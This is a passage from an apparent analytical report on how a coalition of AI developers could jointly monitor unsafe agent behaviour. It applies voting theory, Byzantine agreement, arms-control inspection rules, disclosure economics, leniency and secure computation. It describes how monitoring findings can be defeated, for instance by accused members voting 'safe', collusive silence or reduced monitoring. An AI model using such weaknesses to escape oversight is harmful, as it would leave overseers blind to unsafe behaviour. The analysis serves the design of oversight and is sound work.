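When members vote strategically, unanimity catches fewer unsafe episodes than the two-of-five rule and flags more than twice as many safe ones. Adding members can make these false flags more common, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer found for juries. Under unanimity with strategic voting, a coalition of three flags 14.6% of safe episodes, a coalition of five flags 18.3%, and a coalition of ten flags 20.9%. In a larger group, a decisive vote implies that more monitors have raised a flag, so members are even more willing to vote for a finding when their own monitors have not.

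The model has other equilibria. If all the other members always vote "safe", for instance, a single member can't change the outcome, so it has no reason to vote differently. Theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium a real coalition would reach. But in a laboratory study by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many subjects under unanimity did vote to convict against their own evidence.

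### Talking before the vote

Members of a real coalition would probably compare logs before voting, which the basic model doesn't allow. Coughlan (2000, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*) adds discussion and the possibility of a mistrial to the model, and argues that unanimity then looks much better.

In the model above, a single "safe" vote clears the accused system. Suppose instead that the coalition must be unanimous to clear a system as well as to condemn it, and that it investigates again if members disagree. A's vote now also matters when the other four all vote "safe", because it determines whether the coalition clears the system or investigates again. When A's monitor raises no flag, it is about 12 times as likely that none of the other four monitors raised one as that all four did. A therefore does best to vote honestly unless a new investigation costs almost nothing.

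Discussion can help even without a mistrial. Suppose the members first disclose what their monitors found. Since all five want a finding when there are at least two flags, they all vote "unsafe" in those cases and "safe" in the rest. A unanimity rule then catches 91.3% of unsafe episodes and wrongly finds 8.1% of safe ones unsafe, the same rates as a two-of-five rule with honest voting. Nobody gains by lying in the discussion, because the truth leads to the outcome everyone wants.

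Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Deliberative Voting*, prove that if voters can talk before they vote, every rule short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. The voting rule may still influence which of those outcomes a group reaches, and the result doesn't guarantee that members will tell the truth.

Discussion is less reliable when members disagree about how much evidence is enough. Suppose B supports a finding only if the episode is at least 90% likely to be unsafe, perhaps because B sells a similar product and would have to withdraw it too. B therefore wants three flags, while the others want two. Under unanimity, the others need B's vote. If two other monitors have raised flags and A's has not, A wants a finding but knows that B will block it. A can win B's vote by falsely claiming that its monitor also raised a flag. C, D and E have the same incentive to lie, so B has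 reason to doubt what all four report.

Under a three-of-five rule, the other four members can outvote B, so they have no need to exaggerate. B may now hide a flag when its report would raise the total from one to two, but the others can expect this and disregard B's silence. The majority rule puts only one member's reports in doubt, compared with four under unanimity.

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) similarly finds, in a general model, that unanimity supports full sharing of information under narrower conditions than other rules do. Feddersen had already said in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

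A coalition can reduce this problem by asking each member for logs that the other members can check, instead of summaries they have to trust. This won't help much if only the accused member has the relevant logs and can choose which ones to show.

### An accused member that always votes no

An accused member's interests differ more sharply than B's. Suppose the coalition is judging one of E's systems, and E votes "safe" whatever its monitor found. The other four vote honestly. Under three-of-five, at least three of those four must now flag the episode, which happens in

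4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 47.5%

of unsafe episodes, down from 68.3%. If D is E's ally and also always votes "safe", perhaps because it rents computers to E, then A, B and C must all raise flags. They do so in only 0.6³, or 21.6%, of unsafe episodes.

| Votes needed | All five honest | E always votes "safe" | E and D always vote "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.0% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 91.3% | 82.1% | 64.8% |
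| 3 of 5 | 68.3% | 47.5% | 21.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 33.7% | 13.0% | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |

A unanimity rule catches no unsafe behaviour once the accused member votes to protect itself. Even when two members vote in E's interest, the two-of-five rule catches almost as much as the three-of-five rule does when all members vote honestly.

These figures may understate the loss, because E probably knows its own systems best. If E's monitor caught 90% of E's unsafe behaviour, the three-of-five rule would catch 78.6% of that behaviour if E were honest, but only 47.5% if E were dishonest.

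A lower threshold is more vulnerable to false accusations. Suppose A always votes "unsafe" on E's systems to hurt a competitor, and everyone else, including E, is honest. The two-of-five rule then flags 34% of E's safe episodes, since a mistaken "unsafe" vote from any one of the other four monitors is enough. The three-of-five rule flags 5.2%.

The coalition can set limits on *k* by deciding how many dishonest members it wants to withstand. If up to *a* members may always vote "safe" and up to *b* may always vote "unsafe", then *k* should satisfy

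*b* < *k* ≤ *n* − *a*.

The first part ensures that false accusers can't produce a finding alone, and the second ensures that the remaining members can reach one without those who always vote "safe". With five members, *k* can be 2, 3 or 4 if the rule must protect against one dishonest member of each kind, but only 3 if it must protect against two of each. Meeting both parts is a minimum requirement, since a rule can do so and still miss most unsafe behaviour.

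### Recusal, weighted votes and vetoes

The simplest remedy is recusal, where the accused member does not vote on its own case. Recusal helps only if the coalition also lowers the threshold. If it still requires three votes, three of the remaining four members must vote "unsafe", just as when E votes "safe", and the coalition catches the same 47.5% of unsafe episodes. A two-of-four rule catches 82.1% of unsafe episodes and flags 5.2% of safe ones.

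E should still have to provide its logs and explain what happened. Losing E's vote matters little if the coalition keeps E's evidence, but without that evidence the other members could have almost nothing to judge.

Deciding who else has a conflict of interest is harder. If the coalition recuses D as E's supplier, requiring two votes out of three catches 64.8% of unsafe episodes and flags 2.8% of safe ones. But A, B and C compete with E and may gain if it has to withdraw a product. A coalition of competitors only can't recuse everyone with an interest, because nobody would be left to vote. Independent evaluators could vote in their place, although they might hesitate to offend a developer whose cooperation they will need in future.

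Recusal is also a problem in a very small coalition because it leaves so few voters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body, which has no public voting rule. If those three were its only voters, recusing one would leave two. With monitors like those in the example, requiring both votes would catch only 36% of unsafe episodes. Requiring one would catch 84% but would also flag 19% of safe episodes.

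Weighting votes by skill can give a dishonest accused member more influence. Suppose the accused member, E, has a monitor that catches 90% of unsafe episodes and flags only 2% of safe ones. Two of the other four monitors flag an episode, and E reports that its monitor found nothing. Starting from even odds, the weighted formula gives a 42% probability that the episode is unsafe, because E's report counts as strong evidence of safety. If E would have made the same report even if the episode was unsafe, its report is worthless, and the other four results alone give a probability of 88%. The coalition should therefore give E's unsupported word no weight in E's own case, however good E's monitor is in other cases.

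Weights based on market share or financial contributions can create a different problem by giving the largest developer an effective veto. If E, the largest, held 45% of the votes and a finding needed 60%, the others could not reach one without E.

A veto lets an accused member block every finding against it, and it lowers detection even when its holder is honest. Suppose the coalition uses a two-of-five rule but requires A to be one of the two. If all five members are honest, this requirement reduces the share of unsafe episodes caught from 91.3% to 58.5%, because A's monitor misses four in ten. It also reduces the false-alarm rate from 8.1% to 3.4%. Requiring a third vote from any member instead is better on both measures, catching 68.3% of unsafe episodes with a false-alarm rate of only 0.9%.

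A coalition could also take away a member's vote on all matters. Member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did this to Syria in April 2021 and barred it from holding office, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. They acted only after prolonged non-compliance, so such a sanction may deter later violations but doesn't stop an accused member from voting in the first case against it.

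### Agreeing on what each member reported

All of these rules depend on the members counting the same votes. If members report to one another privately, E can tell A that E's own monitor raised a flag and tell B that it found nothing. Under a two-of-five rule, A may then count two flags and stop work while B counts one and continues.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied this difficulty in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, for computer networks whose faulty components send conflicting information to different parts. They described it in terms of a group of generals, some of whom may be traitors, who surround an enemy city and communicate by messenger. A solution must ensure that all the loyal generals settle on the same plan and that they follow any order a loyal general sends. Computer scientists call this outcome *Byzantine agreement*.

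Three members can't reliably agree on a joint finding if one of them may lie. If E tells A "unsafe" but B tells A that E said "safe", then either E gave them different reports or B is lying about what it heard. A can't tell which, so it doesn't know whether to trust E's report.

With four members, A, B, D and E, a second round of messages solves the problem:

1. E sends its report to A, B and D. Suppose it dishonestly tells A and B "unsafe" and D "safe".
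2. A, B and D each tell the other two what E reported to them.
3. Each of the three now has two reports of "unsafe" and one of "safe", so all three take "unsafe" as E's report.

The method also works if E is honest and D lies. E tells everyone "unsafe", but D claims to have heard "safe". A hears "unsafe" from both E and B, and B hears it from both E and A, so each has a two-to-one majority against D's claim.

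In general, Lamport and colleagues proved that without signed messages, *n* members can tolerate *f* arbitrary liars only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Five developers can therefore tolerate one liar, but tolerating two would require at least seven. According to course notes from Imperial College London, the solution also requires a communication network in which every message arrives correctly, the recipient knows who sent it, and members can detect a missing message. Without the last condition, E could stall the others by staying silent.

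Signed messages make the problem much easier. If nobody can forge E's digital signature and everyone can check it, B can't misrepresent E's report to A. If E signs "unsafe" for A and "safe" for B, A and B can compare messages and prove that E contradicted itself. According to *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, the problem with signed messages has a solution as long as at least two generals are loyal. A neutral intermediary that publishes every report to all members at once could achieve much the same thing, but everyone would have to trust it.

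Byzantine agreement ensures that the honest members agree, but what they agree on may be false. If E signs a false report that its monitor found nothing and sends it to everyone, the honest members will correctly agree on what E reported. They will also agree if all their monitors missed the same unsafe behaviour. The coalition still needs evidence to decide whether the reports are true, and a *k*-of-*n* rule to combine them into a finding.

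### Who has to win the vote

Coalitions also have to decide what happens if too few members vote either way. When this happens after one state requests an inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead under one arms-control treaty but not under a second. In both cases the vote is on whether to look for evidence, and any decision about guilt comes later.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. The treaty text in CTBTO (2023) gives the council 96 hours to decide. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but can't vote. Because the threshold is a fixed number of votes, abstentions and recusals have the same effect as votes against. If neither party sits on the council, 22 members can block an inspection by not supporting it, and if both do, 20 other members can.

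Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any state party can request a "challenge inspection" of another. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all council members vote to stop it because they judge the request to be frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision. The council has 41 members, according to the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy, so at least 31 must vote to stop the inspection. It therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members abstain or vote against stopping it, or at least nine if both parties sit on the council.

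The five developers show how much the default matters. Suppose A asks to inspect E's logs, neither A nor E votes, and B, C and D vote according to their own monitors. A rule like the test-ban treaty's, needing three yes votes out of five members, requires all three to agree. A rule like the chemical-weapons convention's lets the inspection proceed unless all three vote to stop it. (The convention's requirement of three quarters of *all* members would be impossible to meet here, so a coalition this small would have to count only those entitled to vote.)

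| | Needs three yes votes | Goes ahead unless all three object |
|---|---|---|
| E's system is unsafe | 21.6% inspected | 93.6% inspected |
| E's system is safe | 0.1% inspected | 27.1% inspected |
| E's system is unsafe and D always sides with E | 0% inspected | 84% inspected |

Letting inspections go ahead by default produces many more unnecessary ones. That may be acceptable if an inspection only involves reading logs and a separate, stricter vote decides whether anyone must stop work. It is less acceptable if inspectors would see trade secrets or if rivals used repeated requests to wear one another down.

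Both treaties try to limit such abuse. If a request is frivolous, the test-ban treaty's council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, temporarily bar it from requesting inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the council. The chemical-weapons council can consider charging the accuser some of the costs.

Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs approval to start but then continues by default. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and a majority of all council members then has 72 hours to vote to end the inspection. A coalition could likewise make investigations hard to open but also hard for the accused member's allies to stop. It could require fresh approval for more intrusive steps, as the treaty does for drilling.

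Neither rule has had a real test. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, had not done so by 2025. The chemical-weapons convention has been in force since 1997, but no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States had instead asked for ad hoc missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

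The convention's rule makes a challenge inspection very hard to stop, but someone still has to request one. The director-general told the council in October 2025 that the Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, cannot open an investigation on its own initiative (OPCW, 2025). A monitoring coalition in which only members can bring cases could have the same problem if developers are reluctant to accuse one another. It could avoid this by letting a neutral intermediary open an investigation whenever the evidence reaches an agreed threshold.

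## Why developers withhold or distort reports

A coalition can count only the detections that its members report. If E finds that its agent copied a customer's passwords and tells nobody, the other developers may never see the logs, and no voting rule can correct for the missing report. Economists have modelled a similar problem among companies that share information about computer break-ins. The models help explain why a company may keep quiet even when every company would be better off if they all shared.

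### Free riding on a partner's spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Spending lowers a firm's own chance of a breach. If the firm shares some of what it learns, that part of its spending also lowers the other firm's chance. In the model, sharing costs nothing and there is no rivalry, so neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach.

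When an outside body sets how much the firms share and can enforce it, each firm's total cost (spending plus expected losses) falls. Security may get better or worse, because each firm relies partly on the other and cuts its own spending. In one numerical example, sharing reduces a firm's spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and raises its chance of a breach from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm's total cost still falls, but the calculation ignores harm to outsiders, who could bear most of the damage from an unsafe AI agent.

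Gordon and colleagues conclude that the firms share nothing if they can choose how much to share. Suppose firms A and B would each spend 10 without sharing, each can share half of what it learns, and shared information replaces a firm's own spending one for one. Each firm announces whether it will share and then decides how much to spend. The table lists A's spending first. Lower spending is better because both firms are equally secure in every cell.

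| | B shares half | B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares half** | 6.7, 6.7 | 10, 5 |
| **A shares nothing** | 5, 10 | 10, 10 |

If developers A and B both share, each spends 6.7 and gets the equivalent of a further 3.3 from the other. If only A withholds, B has to spend the full 10 and A benefits from half of that, so A spends only 5. Withholding therefore saves A 1.7, even though it doesn't compete with B. Once B withholds too, A spends 10 whether or not it shares, so any cost of sharing, however small, is enough to keep both from sharing.

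### When rivals gain from sharing

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition by modelling two firms that sell similar products. The firms choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. If a firm shares information, customers may learn about its breaches through a leak. Sharing also lowers the other firm's security costs and makes customers more confident in that firm's product.

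In this model, a firm can gain from strengthening its rival, because a rival with stronger demand raises its prices, which lets the first firm charge more too. Firms whose products are close substitutes have the most to gain from weaker price competition, so they share more. Larger firms also share more, because the benefit applies to more sales. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does the same, provided that one firm's investment doesn't take too many customers from the other.

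These results hold only if sharing raises demand for the rival's product. If it lowers demand instead, Gal-Or and Ghose find that two similar firms share nothing. Sharing could have either effect in AI. Customers may trust A and B more if they hear that the two compare faults, or a report about A's coding agent may put them off coding agents altogether. Even when sharing raises demand, part of the firms' gain comes from higher prices, and they need extra incentives to share as much as would be best for society.

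### Why silence can look bad, and why it often doesn't

Outsiders may pressure a developer to publish by drawing conclusions from its silence. Suppose all developers have run the same safety test, scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Customers pay more for a safer product, and a developer can hide its score but can't fake it. If only developers with scores above 90 publish, the silent ones average 45, so any developer scoring between 45 and 90 gains by publishing. The remaining silent developers then average 22.5, and those above 22.5 publish too. This continues until only the worst possible score stays hidden. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Smith illustrates it with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

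Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them does best to disclose everything, because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable. Milgrom points out that this is an extreme case of verification, since the buyer can, in effect, check the claim "I have reported everything I know."

Customers and rival developers can rarely check whether a developer that reports nothing has found nothing. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers might withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the best-known version of Dye's model, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

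In the safety-test example, let *u* be the share of developers that have no result. Those that have one hide it if it falls below a threshold *T*, where

*u* · (50 − *T*) = (1 − *u*) · *T*² / 200.

If half of the developers have no result, the others hide every score below 41. This cutoff falls to 24 if one in ten has no result, and to 9 if one in a hundred has none. Unsafe behaviour in ordinary use fits this model well, because most developers that report nothing in a given week may have had nothing to report.

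A coalition can therefore get more disclosure by making it clearer who has something to disclose. In a related model in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999), firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. If all members had to run the same tests by the same date, a missing result would look suspicious, but this wouldn't help with unexpected incidents.

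The pressure to disclose can also weaken if disclosure harms the developer, for instance by revealing a proprietary technique. If publishing does a developer as much harm as losing 10 points, developers hide scores below 20, even when everyone knows that they all ran the test. The pressure can also weaken if outsiders read too little into silence. In the model in *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, share prices don't fully reflect what non-disclosure implies, so firms disclose less.

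### When reporting pays

A developer that has detected unsafe behaviour in its own system can compare what it loses by reporting with what it risks by hiding. Let *H* be the harm that reporting does to it, *R* what reporting earns in return, *q* the chance that others discover a concealed incident, and *F* the penalty if they do. Reporting is at least as good as hiding if

*q* · *F* ≥ *H* − *R*.

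Suppose reporting an incident would cost developer E 10 in lost customers and delayed products, and earn it 4 in goodwill and useful warnings from other members. The penalty for concealment is 30. Reporting has a net cost of 6, so E will report only if the chance of discovery is at least 6/30, or 20%. If reporting earned 7 instead of 4, a 10% chance would be enough. If the penalty were below 6, E would hide the incident even if discovery were certain.

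*F* should include everything E loses when others discover the incident. If the coalition fines E 30 and E also loses the 10 in business it was trying to keep, *F* is 40 and the required chance falls to 15%.

The coalition's standard of proof affects *q*. Suppose each of the other four developers independently sees evidence of one in ten of E's incidents and catches 60% of those it sees. There is then a 22% chance that at least one of them catches a hidden incident, which is just enough to make E report. But if the coalition punishes concealment only when at least two members have caught it, the chance falls to 2%, and the penalty would have to be about 300 to make E report.

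A developer can also delay a report instead of suppressing it. If the coalition penalises only incidents that are never reported, a member can report late without penalty. *Not Only What But also When*, which models the timing of disclosure, predicts that managers disclose earlier when they care more about the short-term share price, for instance before issuing new shares. A coalition that wants prompt reports would need a deadline or a penalty that grows with the delay.

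### False and exaggerated reports

A member may also report things that didn't happen. Suppose A would gain 8 if the coalition wrongly condemned E's product, and a false accusation has a 30% chance of succeeding. A's expected gain from lying is 2.4. If the coalition has a 20% chance of exposing the lie and fines A 10, the expected penalty is 2, so A still benefits on average. The fine would have to be more than 12 to deter A.

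Fining every mistaken accusation would deter honest members from reporting. If 5% of cases are unsafe, a flag from one of the monitors in the five-developer example is right only 24% of the time, so an honest member that reported every flag would be fined for about three in four reports. The coalition should instead punish members for claiming flags that their monitors never raised. It could check this by having members send their monitors' results to a neutral intermediary before they know what the others found.

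Exaggeration is harder to prove, because every item in the report may be true. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only some of the facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. If a panel will read only three of 20 logs, an accuser would likewise pick the three most damaging, while E, in its own defence, would pick the three most harmless. Milgrom's buyer expects this and assumes that the missing facts are no better than the worst one shown. A panel can allow for selection in the same way if it knows how many logs there are, or it can choose the logs itself.

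Members may distort reports about themselves to influence their rivals. Gordon and colleagues describe a model by Ziv (1993) in which members of a trade association report their production costs. Each has an incentive to understate its costs so that competitors leave it more of the market. Ziv proposes a fee that falls as the reported cost rises, so a member that understates its costs pays more. An AI developer might similarly overstate how well its safeguards work to persuade its rivals that they need to pause and it does not.

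Having more potential reporters doesn't always help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that, under some conditions, if concealing or falsifying information has a downside for the party doing it, an informed party reveals more when others do too. If disclosing information has a downside instead, each party reveals less when others reveal more, and the person they are trying to inform can end up worse off with additional sources. If B and C both have evidence against E, and accusing E means losing E's business, each may wait for the other to speak.

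### Leniency for the first to report

A developer that has hidden an incident has a further reason to keep hiding it, since reporting it would mean admitting the concealment and facing the penalty. *Leniency* removes this obstacle by waiving the penalty for the first member to report. Competition authorities use it against price-fixing cartels, whose members all know about one another's offence.

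Suppose an incident involved A's agent and B's servers, and both companies hid it. Reporting first still has a net cost of 6. If both stay silent, there is a 10% chance that somebody else discovers the incident and each pays 30, so the expected cost of silence is 3 each. Neither wants to report if it trusts the other to stay silent. But if only B reports, A pays 30. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, which costs 6, or second, which costs 30, so its expected cost is 18. A should report if it thinks B is more than 20% likely to do so.

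Leniency can fail even here, because two companies that trust each other enough will both stay silent. When only E knows what its agent did, leniency creates no race to report, and the coalition still depends on the chance of discovery.

Leniency can also encourage members to wait. Suppose E hides an incident but, half of the time, notices that discovery is close and confesses in time to escape the penalty. E then loses an average of 18 instead of 30 when discovery comes, and the chance of discovery needed to make E report at once rises from 20% to 33%. The coalition could refuse leniency once an investigation has begun, or reduce it with every week of delay.

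Leniency may also invite false accusations, because a developer that escapes punishment by implicating a partner has reason to exaggerate the partner's role. The coalition should therefore make leniency conditional on evidence that others can check. A coalition also cannot waive what its members owe to customers or courts. If those liabilities are much larger than the coalition's own penalties, leniency will do little to encourage reporting.

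### Penalties after an audit

An auditor that inspects members' records can raise the chance of discovery even when no other member has seen the incident. If it inspects E's logs for a random quarter of the weeks in a year and finds 80% of the concealed incidents in those logs, the overall chance of discovery is 20%. That is just enough in the earlier example, provided E can't delete or alter the logs first.

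A penalty for withholding information may not deter it if discovery is unlikely. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who may withhold an estimate of an asset's value. An investigator exposes the concealment with probability *q*, and the seller then pays the buyer β times the amount the buyer overpaid. If the seller keeps the original price and buyers' willingness to pay stays the same, the threat does not change the seller's decision when *q*β is below 1. At a 20% chance of discovery, damages must exceed five times the overpayment to deter anyone. The reporting condition gives the same multiple, since E's penalty of 30 is five times the 6 that E saves by hiding.

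Below that level, Dye finds that larger damages can even reduce disclosure for a wide range of parameter values. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more profitable. A coalition could avoid this effect by collecting fines for a common fund instead of compensating customers.

An AI coalition that requires developers to report only serious incidents might learn about the worst incidents and the most flattering results, but little about the near misses in between. Franke and Simons (2023) find a similar pattern when they combine Dye's 1985 model with a rule that requires firms below a certain value to disclose, backed by uncertain enforcement. In their model, low-value firms comply, high-value firms volunteer their good news, and those in the middle stay silent.

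A developer can also escape a penalty for hiding detections by not looking for unsafe behaviour. If E reduces its monitoring, it has less to conceal and the auditor has fewer alerts to find in its records. The coalition would have to require a minimum level of monitoring and test whether developers meet it, perhaps by planting episodes known to be unsafe and checking whether they are detected.

Gordon and colleagues suggest a charge that doesn't depend on proving concealment. Each firm pays the other's actual losses from breaches and receives a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would average if both firms shared fully and spent the right amount. If both do so, the charge and subsidy cancel out on average. A firm that withholds a useful warning pays for the resulting harm, so it has reason to share everything. But the scheme assumes that the organisation can verify losses and knows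 how each firm's spending affects its risk. Competing AI developers could exaggerate their losses to raise a rival's bill.

### Scoring one report against another

Sometimes even an audit cannot establish the truth. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, propose a way to reward honest reports without knowing the right answer. Their method, *peer prediction*, pays each person according to how well their report predicts what another person will report.

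Take two of the monitors in the example, A's and B's, and suppose that half of the episodes they examine are unsafe. If A's monitor raises a flag, there is a 53% chance that B's does too. If A's monitor is silent, the chance is 25%. The coalition therefore treats "flag" from A as a forecast of 53% and "nothing" as a forecast of 25%. It gives A 100 points, minus 100 times the square of the forecast's error. A's score is then:

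| | B reports a flag | B reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports a flag** | 78 | 72 |
| **A reports nothing** | 44 | 94 |

If B reports honestly, A does best by reporting honestly too. When A's monitor raises a flag, A scores 75 on average for reporting it and 68 for hiding it. When the monitor raises no flag, A scores 81 for reporting none and 74 for inventing one. Likewise, B does best by reporting honestly if A does.

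The scheme has other equilibria in which the reports carry no information. If B always reports nothing, A does best to report nothing too, and both score 94 every time, compared with an average of 79 for honest reporting. If both always report a flag, each scores 78, and neither gains by changing its report alone. Developers that already prefer not to report incidents could earn the highest scores by agreeing to stay silent. Adding planted episodes, scored against the known answer, would make silence less attractive.

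The points must also be worth enough to outweigh A's loss from reporting honestly. Honesty earns A about 7.5 points more than lying, so if that loss is a net 6, each point must be worth at least 0.8. The coalition also needs to know how accurate the monitors are and how common unsafe behaviour is, because it calculates the forecasts from those figures. B must have seen the same episode, so the scheme can't cover incidents that only the accused member can observe.

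Peer prediction works worst for the most valuable reports. If A discovers a new kind of unsafe behaviour and knows that B's monitor can't detect it, A expects B to report nothing. A then scores 94 for staying silent and 72 for telling the truth.

### Revealing totals but not individual reports

Another approach is to reduce the harm that reporting does to the reporter, as aviation's confidential reporting system is meant to do. A neutral intermediary can keep a reporter's name secret, but members have to trust it. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, after claiming in 2003 that CERT had passed the company's reports to third parties.

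*Secure computation* lets members calculate a joint result without showing anyone their individual figures. Suppose A, B and C have had 3, 5 and 1 incidents. Each splits its figure into three pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends the others to the other two developers:

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From A** | 7 | −10 | 6 | 3 |
| **From B** | 2 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
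| **From C** | −3 | 8 | −4 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and publishes only that sum. The three sums add up to 9, the total number of incidents. Real systems choose the pieces at random from a very large range, so nobody can learn anything about a developer's figure from a single piece.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) platform SCRAM, described by de Castro, Lo, Reynolds and colleagues (2020) in *SCRAM*, uses secure computation to let companies combine data on cyberattacks and their costs without revealing sensitive details to competitors. Companies previously needed a trusted third party for this, and attackers could break into that party's systems, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment*, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory,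 applies the technique to deciding which security updates an organisation should install first.

Secrecy lowers *H*, the harm to E, in the reporting condition. If secrecy reduces that harm from 10 to 5 and E still gets 4 in return, the required chance of discovery falls from 20% to about 3%. But a secret report earns E no public credit. If the harm were 5 and the return fell to zero, the required chance would be about 17%, only slightly below the original 20%.

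Totals can still reveal individual members' figures when the group is small. With two members, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. With three, any two can combine their figures to work out the third's. The MIT thesis *Advancing SCRAM* proposes stronger privacy protection for small datasets, which would matter for a coalition of a few large AI developers.

Secure computation also doesn't check what members enter. If C had 4 incidents and reports 1, the inputs stay private but the total is wrong. Even a correct total of 9 shows that incidents are happening but not which agent to stop or how to fix it.

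Members could also use the technique for voting, revealing only whether at least two of them flagged a particular episode. That would protect a member that is afraid to accuse a business partner, but also a rival making a false accusation, unless the coalition could verify the evidence behind each secret vote.

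## Who joins, who stays and when detection deters

A coalition's fines, audits and offers of leniency apply only to its members. A developer that dislikes the rules can stay out or leave and still get some of the benefit, because the members' warnings and safer products help outsiders too. Economists who study price cartels and environmental treaties have asked how large a group can grow before its members would do better outside it. Others have modelled how likely detection must be before the members that stay also keep their promises.

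### When nobody wants to leave or join

d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, imagine an industry of *n* identical firms, *k* of which form a cartel. The cartel holds back its output to raise the price, while the other firms sell as much as they like at the higher price. Outsiders therefore always earn more than members. A member may still prefer to stay, because leaving would weaken the cartel and could lower the price enough to wipe out what it gained by leaving.

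Let M(*k*) be what each member gets when there are *k* members, and O(*k*) what each outsider gets. The cartel is *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving:

O(*k* − 1) ≤ M(*k*).

It is *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining:

M(*k* + 1) ≤ O(*k*).

A coalition is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that the industry they model always has at least one stable cartel. Their proof starts with a single member and adds firms until no outsider gains by joining or every firm is in. The last firm to join gained by joining and therefore has no reason to leave. In their worked example, the stable cartel has exactly three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. But if firms are so small that one departure has no effect on the price, no cartel is stable.

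### Six developers, three members

In this example, six developers, A to F, can join a monitoring coalition. Monitoring costs each member 1 a year, and each member's monitoring is worth 0.4 a year to every developer, inside or outside the coalition. The members decide together whether to monitor, and they stop if monitoring would leave them worse off. With *k* members monitoring, each member nets 0.4*k* − 1 and each outsider gets 0.4*k*.

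| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 (monitoring would lose money) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | – | 8.4 |

Only a coalition of three is stable. If one of the three leaves, the other two would each lose 0.2 by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gets nothing instead of 0.2. A fourth developer would net 0.6 by joining but already gets 1.2 outside. A coalition of all six would be better for everyone, including the three free riders, but it isn't stable because any member can leave and get 2.0 instead of 1.4.

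The result holds only if the two remaining members stop monitoring. If they continued, out of habit or because a law required it, the developer that left would get 0.8, and even the coalition of three would break up.

The example follows a model in Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, which deals with states. In that model the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it gives each party. Here that is 1/0.4, or 2.5, which gives three. Changing the benefit produces an awkward pattern:

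| Benefit to each developer | Stable number of members | Total gain with that coalition | Total gain if all six joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

All six developers join only when monitoring is barely worth its cost. When it is worth more, two or three are willing to monitor without the rest, who can rely on them instead of joining.

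Barrett (1994) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, using two models of treaties that no outside authority enforces. When many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little to improve on having no agreement. A chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization works through an example from Barrett's research in which ten identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut. Their total net benefit is 38,000 without an agreement, 57,200 with the largest stable one, which has three members, and 200,000 with full cooperation. The stable agreement therefore achieves about 12% of the possible gain. With other assumptions about costs and benefits, the chapter reports stable agreements of anything from no countries to all of them.

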